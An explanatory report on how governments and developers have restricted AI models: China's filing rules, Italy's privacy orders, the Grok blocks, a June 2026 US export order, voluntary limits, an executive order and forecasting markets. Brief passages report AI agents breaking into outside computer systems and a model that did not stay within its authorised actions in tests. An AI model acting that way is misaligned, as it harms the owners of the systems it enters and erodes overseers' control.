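Several governments had already restricted AI systems. Italy acted against the companies behind Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek between 2023 and 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. China has run a general system of checks since August 2023. These governments were mainly concerned with personal data, the protection of children or illegal content, and none gave a model's power as its main reason. Whether the US order of 12 June 2026 was the first therefore depends largely on which grounds for restriction count.

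### China's filing system

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and six other government bodies issued rules on generative AI in July 2023. According to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the rules took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. They don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything.

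Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this covers almost any public chatbot, because people can use one to write and discuss political material.

Article 17 refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms instead of setting its own deadline. Under those rules, a company files within ten working days after its service starts. But in practice, regulators have expected companies to wait for clearance before releasing chatbots. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies had been cleared.

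The assessment covers the training data, the model and the company's safety measures, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. To pass under the 2024 version, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the test questions, which the company draws from a bank of at least 2,000. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

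Most of the 31 risks on the official list concern content, starting with material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The requirements also advise companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but the pass marks don't cover these dangers. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language* likewise describes the 2023 rules as concerned particularly with "information content safety and security".

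A company that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't provide a penalty, regulators can warn the company or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies block it by technical means.

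A refusal to clear a service could be a binding restriction, but China's regulator publishes only the services it has cleared, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. China may therefore have stopped a model before launch as early as 2023 without outsiders knowing. Such a refusal might have been made on security grounds, since the rules forbid content that endangers national security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is hard to tell from a translation whether officials were worried about a dangerous tool or an unwelcome opinion.

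China has since applied the same approach to AI companions. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft of the rules would have required a security assessment when a company launched such a service and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. Customers could still use the underlying models for other purposes, so this was not a binding restriction on a model.

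### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58 lets it limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer users without processing what they type, so an order covering all users in a country effectively bans the chatbot there, even though Article 58 isn't formally a power to ban chatbots.

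On 2 February 2023 the Garante used this power against Luka, the US company behind Replika, an app offering a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, partner or mentor. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press tests that had pointed to risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it didn't block users who said they were underage. Some reviewers had complained about sexual content. Luka had to immediately stop processing the data of all users in Italy, and disobeying the order carried a criminal penalty as well as fines.

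There is a good case that the Replika order was issued on safety grounds. It is based on privacy law and lists only breaches of the GDPR, but the reason it gives for urgency is that the chatbot could harm children. Its target makes it a weaker example, because it concerned a companionship app rather than a general-purpose model. The Garante's later press release, *AI*, reports that the authority fined Luka €5 million and opened a new investigation into how the company had trained the model behind the app.

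The ChatGPT order followed on 30 March 2023. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the case began with press reports about a bug in ChatGPT ten days earlier. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which compares two machine translations of the order, shows four main complaints:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no suitable legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms.
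- ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children under 13 could receive unsuitable answers.

The last complaint is about safety, but the others are about data, and the order applied a law about data. It covered only people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Unlike Anthropic in 2026, OpenAI only had to work out where its users were, so it could obey the order without blocking anyone else.

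The president of the Garante had signed the order alone as an urgent measure, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April. By then OpenAI's managers had met the panel by video and asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, none of which dealt with what the model could do. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including a public notice about how it trained its algorithms, tools that let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected, and an age gate for users in Italy. It also had to submit a plan for proper age checks by the end of May and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

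ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The shutdown lasted about four weeks, ten days longer than the one that followed the US order. In both cases, the company negotiated, and no court ruled on the order while it was in force.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports that a judge in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns the 2024 decision, not the March 2023 order, so it doesn't settle whether the Garante was entitled to stop ChatGPT.

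### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it claimed could match OpenAI's o1, and its chatbot quickly gained millions of users. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

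DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people could still reach the service through its website. In the order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English, that the company had appointed no representative in the EU, and that storing users' data in China violated the GDPR's security rules. Those rules protect personal data, so the order was based on privacy, not national security. The Garante called the limit on DeepSeek "definitive", whereas the limits on Replika and ChatGPT had been temporary. The DeepSeek limit was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

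The order applied only to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so Italians could still download the model or use a copy that another company hosted. A privacy order has little effect on such copies, because a person who runs the model at home sends no data to DeepSeek.

South Korea also had DeepSeek's app removed from its app stores, but it did so by asking the company. Its Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had passed user data, including the content of prompts, to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to the commission's press release, quoted in Fortune (2025), it "recommended" a temporary suspension and DeepSeek "accepted". The app was removed at 6 pm on 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who had already installed it could keep using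 it.

Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025) nevertheless describes the measure as an order. The regulator's own wording is better evidence, and under that wording the suspension was a requested restriction, which counts only under the broad reading. DeepSeek later accepted formal recommendations on privacy and resumed downloads on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension. Christakis and Raj note that these recommendations then gained the force of binding orders. However, they governed how DeepSeek handled data, and by that time Koreans could download the app again.

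Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to remove its apps from the German app stores or bring them into line with the GDPR. DeepSeek did neither. In June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both companies left them up. This attempt doesn't count under either reading because nobody lost access. Treating a request as equivalent to an order is risky, since South Korea and Berlin made similar requests of DeepSeek and only South Korea's succeeded. Christakis and Raj attribute part of the difference to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which made its requests harder to ignore.

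### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Before the Grok blocks, regulators had already dealt with apps that create fake nude images. Garante (2026) reports that the Italian authority provisionally restricted one called Clothoff in 2025. Grok, by contrast, is a general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X. Around the turn of the year, X users began asking it to turn photos of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images.

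Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' online security. The ministry acted under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok the next day, after sending notices to X and xAI. The regulator thought the companies' replies relied too heavily on users reporting harmful images, and that the tool should have refused to make them. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days that month.

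The blocks ended after X promised or added safeguards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February on the condition that X keep its commitments.

These countries' reason for acting is best described as illegal content, because they objected to fake nudes that people were already making with Grok and sharing. Grok's ability to produce convincing fake nudes could be considered a dangerous capability, but many other image generators have it too. Protecting women and children from abuse is also a safety aim in the ordinary sense.

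The legal duty is harder to classify. X and xAI had a duty to keep illegal images off the service, but the block was a technical measure that internet providers carried out, and xAI did not have to withdraw Grok. The Grok blocks therefore narrowly fail the strict test, as the US chip controls do, although it made no difference to someone in Jakarta who wanted to use Grok who had the duty. A forecasting question that counts any government block should count Indonesia's.

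### What the United Kingdom can do

The UK has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests new models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a launch. UK authorities have some older powers that could remove a model from the market or limit who gets it, but each covers only part of the problem.

The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as the Garante did. In October 2023, it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in the UK until it had properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a new assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024 without stopping the service.

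The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, can act against illegal content under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January 2026, when Indonesia and Malaysia were already blocking the chatbot. As passed in 2023, the act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that does none of these things could fall outside it.

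National security powers are closer to the concern behind the June order. Under UK export rules, the government can tell an exporter that it needs a licence because of a suspected military or weapons use, similar to an is-informed letter. This could stop a developer in London from sending model weights to a particular buyer abroad. It would do little against a US company serving British customers from American data centres, because nothing would be exported from the UK.

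Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block a deal that gives someone control of sensitive technology. In July 2022, they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The act covers acquisitions of companies and assets, so ministers could use it to keep a model's weights from a particular buyer, but it isn't designed to stop a developer from selling ordinary subscriptions.

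If the UK institute found that a US model could help people hack hospitals, the government would therefore have no obvious way to order the developer to keep it from British customers. It could ask the developer to wait, or look for a privacy or content problem that would let a regulator act. A restriction on privacy or content grounds would probably count only under the broad reading, even if the real worry was the model's hacking ability.

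### Which restriction came first?

Which restrictions came first depends on what counts as an AI model. On 10 February 2022, a year before the Replika order, the Garante fined Clearview AI, a company that identifies people by comparing photos with a huge collection of faces from the internet, and banned it from processing the data of people in Italy. Regulators in other countries had acted against the company earlier. Clearview's service relies on AI, but the orders were mainly about its collection of photos, so the table below covers only generative AI.

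The ChatGPT order is the earliest known case in which an authority made a developer withdraw a general-purpose chatbot. The US order of June 2026 is the first on safety or security grounds that clearly meets all five conditions, though the Replika and Grok cases each fail on only one debatable point. The US order is also the first based on danger from a model's capabilities, because the earlier authorities would have acted the same way against a much weaker model with the same data practices or filters.

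No authority is known to have legally blocked a particular general-purpose model before its release. The nearest public case is Google's Bard chatbot. Google postponed its EU launch in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy, and Bard launched there a month later. The regulator had not issued an order, so the delay was at most a requested restriction. China could have refused a model's release without publishing the decision, which would fill this gap in the table.

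No known case qualifies under a law written for AI safety either. The European Commission has not yet used its power under the AI Act to withdraw a model. China's 2023 AI rules allow suspensions, but their checks are mostly about content, so they probably don't count as an AI safety law if that means a law against dangerous capabilities.

| Reading | First known binding restriction | Date | Nearest rival |
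|---|---|---|---|
| Any ground | Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | Italy's order against Replika, 2 February 2023, if an app for one purpose counts |
| Any safety or security ground | US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Replika, on the same condition; Indonesia's block of Grok, 10 January 2026, if a duty on internet providers is enough |
| Danger from a model's capabilities | US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | |
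| A block before release | | | A refusal under China's filing rules, if one came to light |
| A block under a law written for AI safety | | | A suspension under China's 2023 rules, if checks on content count as AI safety |

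## How do voluntary and requested limits differ from an order?

Developers withheld or limited several models in 2026 without a legal order. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April by its own choice. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked. In September, OpenAI limited what GPT-6 Astra could do and shelved the next version. To a customer without access, these decisions look much like the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They differ from it in who made the decision, who could reverse it, and what the developer would have risked by going ahead.

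### Three limits without an order

Anthropic said in April that it would give Mythos to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic chose the first partners and could have ended the limit at any time, but if it had launched the model broadly, it would have faced blame, and perhaps lawsuits, after any attack that used it. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations and objected to Anthropic's additions, so the company no longer had full control over who got access. A limit can therefore start as a company's own choice and become partly a government request without anyone announcing the change.

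OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it released the model that day only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and said OpenAI was working with officials to make the model generally available quickly. The limit ended on 9 July, after 13 days.

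Accounts differ on who chose the users. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds as if it only informed officials, while press reports described officials approving customers one by one. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI proposed names and officials could object. Legally, OpenAI could have ignored the request and released the model to everyone. But Fable 5 was still offline on 26 June, so OpenAI had good reason to fear a similar letter.

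GPT-6 Astra differs because ordinary customers did get the model. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its own safety framework. The company limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI made both decisions and can reverse them.

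A limit that a company sets for itself can have some legal force. If OpenAI's safety framework requires a limit on Astra, dropping the limit could violate California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. But OpenAI could change its framework first, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra |
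|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI |
| Who chose the users | Anthropic at first; officials later approved a list | OpenAI, reportedly with officials' approval | OpenAI |
| Cost of going ahead | Blame and possible lawsuits after an attack | No legal penalty, but the risk of an export order | Blame, possible lawsuits and perhaps a fine in California |
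| Who could end the limit | Anthropic | OpenAI in law; in practice it worked towards officials' agreement | OpenAI |

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Officials already had a policy on early access to new models when they approached OpenAI in June. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills and decide how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model".

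The process has four steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's trade secrets and keep the model secure.
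4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Suppose a developer wants to release a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public in April. It could give the government access on 30 January and continue its own tests during the review. If those tests take a month anyway, the review doesn't delay the release. A developer that has already finished testing could be delayed by the full 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) therefore advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review period.

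The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during those 30 days. It sets no pass mark and gives officials no power to extend the review or refuse a release. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes the label "covered" as closer to a risk warning than a seal of approval. She also points out that the NSA director does not have to wait for a developer to ask, so the government could label a model without the developer's cooperation. The threshold concerns only cyber skills, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

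Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This wording applies only to that section, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could demand an export licence from Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The Center for American Progress calls the order and the licence demand a stark contradiction, which is fair as a comment on policy but not on the legal text. A developer also could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because section 5(c) says that the order creates no enforceable rights.

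The government was already testing new models before the order. Tillipman says the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its predecessor had public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The order added a classified label and gave the government a role in choosing the first outside users. A week after Trump signed it, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order.

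Developers also had some influence over the terms. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Tillipman reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft a few hours before it was due to start, after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One of their concerns was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

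The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three possible gaps in the voluntary review: major developers might decline to take part, the threshold might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Making the review compulsory would close only the first gap. The briefing also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

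### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

In early July, while GPT-5.6 was still limited, officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration completed the framework in early August but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

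OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) describes the complaints of developers with less access in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large developer that knows the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, while a small one may not learn that its model is covered until an official calls.

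In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Developers who knew a test's questions could train their models to do well on it, which is a good reason to keep part of the framework secret. Tillipman argues that this justifies hiding the test items and threat scenarios, but not the standard itself or the means of challenging a decision. In October, Conner still listed basic open questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers that join it may share models with foreign governments.

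Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord, on 29 September, after months in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Duball gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised outside evaluations, an independent board committee to review progress, and internal controls over what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.

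Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Gold and Talcott (2026) had raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* before the text came out. None of the reported promises lets the government delay a launch. An outside auditor might persuade a company's board to hold back an unsafe model, but that would still be the company's choice.

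The accord had become more specific by December. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days for its work, which would take it to about 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

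- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't create a penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

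### Is this licensing in practice?

In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system, though it is formally voluntary. He bases this on how several steps work together and doesn't claim that any one of them amounts to a licence. Some parts of his argument are stronger than others.

Conner begins with the June order, which showed that the government could remove a leading model within hours and was willing to do so. This is hard to dispute, although the threat is weaker against a company prepared to serve only US citizens in the United States.

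He argues that other developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. His main evidence is that OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after the June order. However, Tillipman reports that within days of Executive Order 14409 being signed, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to covered models. So even before the June order, OpenAI may have been willing to let officials test its models. A limited launch was a much bigger concession, and Altman's "bad news" suggests that OpenAI didn't want to make it. The June order probably helps to explain that concession, but wanting to keep good relations with a major customer could have been enough on its own.

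Conner also points to how the limit ended. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which came the next day. Of all the facts in the case, this looks most like a licence. Altman's own account also suggests that the company was waiting for officials to agree, though "green light" is a reporter's phrase and OpenAI might have launched soon anyway.

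Finally, Conner objects that officials could set standards and choose early users in secret. He imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. That would seem to conflict with the executive order, which ties early access to secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. But the order gives the excluded committee no way to enforce that purpose, and with an unpublished framework, the committee might never learn that its rival had early access.

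Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion by looking at government purchasing. The government can make review a condition of selling to it, without using export controls. An agency could exclude companies that skip the review, or give better marks to those that take part. A contractor that uses a model in its own product could then pass the demand on to the model's developer. She compares this to FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud services that began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies. This pressure would survive a court ruling against the June order. But it would mainly compel developers to take part in testing, and a company that lost federal business could still sell its model to the public.

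Lawyers advising companies have reached a similar view. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says that taking part in the framework may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The administration replies that companies decide for themselves. Executive Order 14409 requires nothing of them and bars its use as a licensing scheme. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described it as "collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the order. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that industry could bargain, and OpenAI's decisions on Astra show that companies also hold models back for their own reasons.

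But this reply is mostly about the text of the order, while the critics are describing what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic refused on 12 June and received a binding order the same day. For the largest developers, "de facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of June and July 2026. It less clearly describes the rest of the year, because the companies themselves set the best-known limits after July. The best test would be for a developer to launch a covered model over officials' objections. If nothing happened to the developer, the critics' case would be much weaker.

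The term also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A normal licensing system has published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. A developer that receives an informal request can't count on any of these.

### When does a request become coercion?

US courts have long had to decide when an official request is really a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity, and gave the lists to local police. An officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and the distributor stopped selling them.

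The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, and the state argued that distributors were free to ignore its notices. The Supreme Court disagreed because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It held that the state had created a system of informal censorship without the safeguards the Constitution requires, such as prompt review by a judge.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over a third party to punish or suppress the group's speech.

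Courts tell persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. No single factor has to be decisive.

In the GPT-5.6 case, the government had power over OpenAI, and the Commerce Department had just used it against a competitor. OpenAI also changed a launch plan that it would have preferred to keep. But there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI or mentioned any consequence of refusing. In *Bantam Books*, by contrast, the notices referred to prosecution. OpenAI would probably need records of its private conversations with officials to win such a case.

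A developer would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. *Vullo* protects people from punishment for their views, and the ability to break into computers is not a view. *Bantam Books* is closer because it concerned keeping works from readers without proper procedure, but courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as protected speech. A developer would have a much stronger claim if officials demanded friendlier political answers before allowing a release, which is one of Conner's fears.

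Customers could also try to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case by social media users who said federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The users had not shown that the platforms acted because of the government instead of their own policies. A company that couldn't use GPT-5.6 in June would have had better evidence of the cause, since OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. But the limit lasted only 13 days, so a court would probably not have ruled before it ended.

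Even if a request were found to be coercive, it would not automatically count as a binding restriction under the five-part test, because a developer can be illegally pressured without being legally required to comply.

### Practical differences, and how to count each case

| | Company's own choice | Government request | Export order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The company decides what to disclose | Either side can disclose it, but neither has to | The letter was not public until Anthropic announced it |
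| Appeal | Customers may have a claim under their contracts | A court can step in if officials coerced the developer | A court can step in only on narrow grounds |
| Duration | Until the company changes its mind | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | 18 days |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Usually none | None in law | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Counts on the strict reading | No | No | Yes |
| Counts on the broad reading | No | Yes, if confirmed | Yes |

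The developer's legal position is a better guide than duration to whether a limit is binding. The request to OpenAI lasted almost as long as the order to Anthropic, but OpenAI could have ended its limit at any time and waited to see how the government reacted. Anthropic would have committed an offence if it had knowingly violated the order.

GPT-5.6 is the case where the wording of a forecasting question matters most. It counts under the looser of the two Manifold questions on OpenAI but not under the stricter one. It also doesn't count under Polymarket's question, because there was no formal federal action and the public had not yet had access to the model.

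Anthropic's initial release of Mythos Preview counts under neither reading. Officials' later approval of its partner list is harder to classify. If they only agreed to names that Anthropic proposed, nobody lost access. If they removed organisations that Anthropic had planned to include, the broad reading would count that as a requested restriction, as long as either side confirmed it.

The limits on Astra don't count either, although the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could still cause a dispute over the loose Manifold question. OpenAI delayed a planned release for safety reasons, which meets half of the question's criteria. A yes resolution would also require evidence that the US government pressed for the delay, but the reported reason was OpenAI's own test results.

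## What did forecasters expect before June 2026, and how did they do?

Forecasters had been estimating the chance of government limits on AI models since at least 2023, but no known question had criteria that the order of 12 June 2026 clearly met. Most questions were about new laws, licences or reviews. One described the order fairly well, but it had closed less than six months before the order was issued.

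### Cutting off foreign users

That question was Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), which covered limits on generative AI before 2026. In December 2024, 48 forecasters put the chance at 22%. By October 2025, 93 forecasters put it at 1.9%. The question closed on 31 December 2025 with no such limit publicly known. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter 163 days later.

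Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* divided the same subject into options by how many users would lose access. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters gave 35% to a ban on some entities, 7% to a ban on everyone outside the US that still allowed licences, and 4% to a ban on 100 or more countries. The second option is close to what Lutnick's letter required. Unless the options exclude one another, the 4% should be at least 7%, because a ban on everyone outside the US also covers at least 100 countries.

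Forecasters were much more confident about controls on exporting the model itself. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* stood at 89% for a ban on transfers to some entities, but only 5% for a ban on transfers to all non-US recipients, with licences possible. Only about a dozen people were forecasting on Metaculus, so neither figure deserves much weight. A question on the same worldwide ban stood at 31% in a September 2024 list that also included Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*.

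The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which included controls on model weights, made such questions harder to settle because the Trump administration announced that May that it would drop the rule. The Metaculus forecast for *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* stood at 75% around the time the rule came out. On Manifold's question of the same name, traders still gave 80% in July 2025, two months after the announcement, but 18% in December. The answer depends on whether the government "enacts" a control when it publishes it or only when it applies it.

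The same problem affects Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models*, which runs to 2028. It stood at 74% in September 2024 and at 77% in November 2025, with 23 traders. The criteria require a policy on exporting frontier models, defined by general capability or training compute, and add that the policy "may also restrict API access". One user commented that the diffusion rule had already made the answer yes. A trader who agreed would have valued a yes share at close to its full payout, while one who thought the rule's withdrawal cancelled it would have been estimating the chance of a new policy. The 77% price mixes these views, so it can't be read as a forecast of anything like the June order. That order also may not meet the criteria, because it named two models and set no threshold.

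### Vetoes, licences and a workshop

In June 2025, the combined forecast of 18 people on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) was a 10% chance of a veto before 2028, with a range of 8% to 15%. It was still 10% after 72 people had taken part. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 49% chance to a requirement for a licence to *develop* frontier models by 2028. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a government that can refuse permission to develop a model can also keep it off the market, so a licence should not be five times as likely as a veto. The licence question had 21 traders, who were betting play money.

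Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents* (2025) covers bans before 2030 on systems that carry out tasks on their own, in any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In July 2025, its ten forecasters gave a combined probability of 28%, but their forecasts ranged from 5% to 80%. A ban on agents would still leave the same model available as an ordinary chatbot.

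The oldest of these forecasts come from a two-day workshop that Metaculus organised in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, and five or six answered a typical question. They gave a 7% chance to an "API restriction policy" by 2027, and a 5% chance to such a policy together with export controls on language models.

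The policy in the 7% forecast resembles the June order but had a different purpose. It was meant to stop a model from improving itself by repeatedly calling its own API. Participants put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the restriction and 67% with it. Export controls were closer to what happened, but the 5% is for both measures together, so the forecast for export controls alone would be at least 5%. The organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

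### Markets on a federal review

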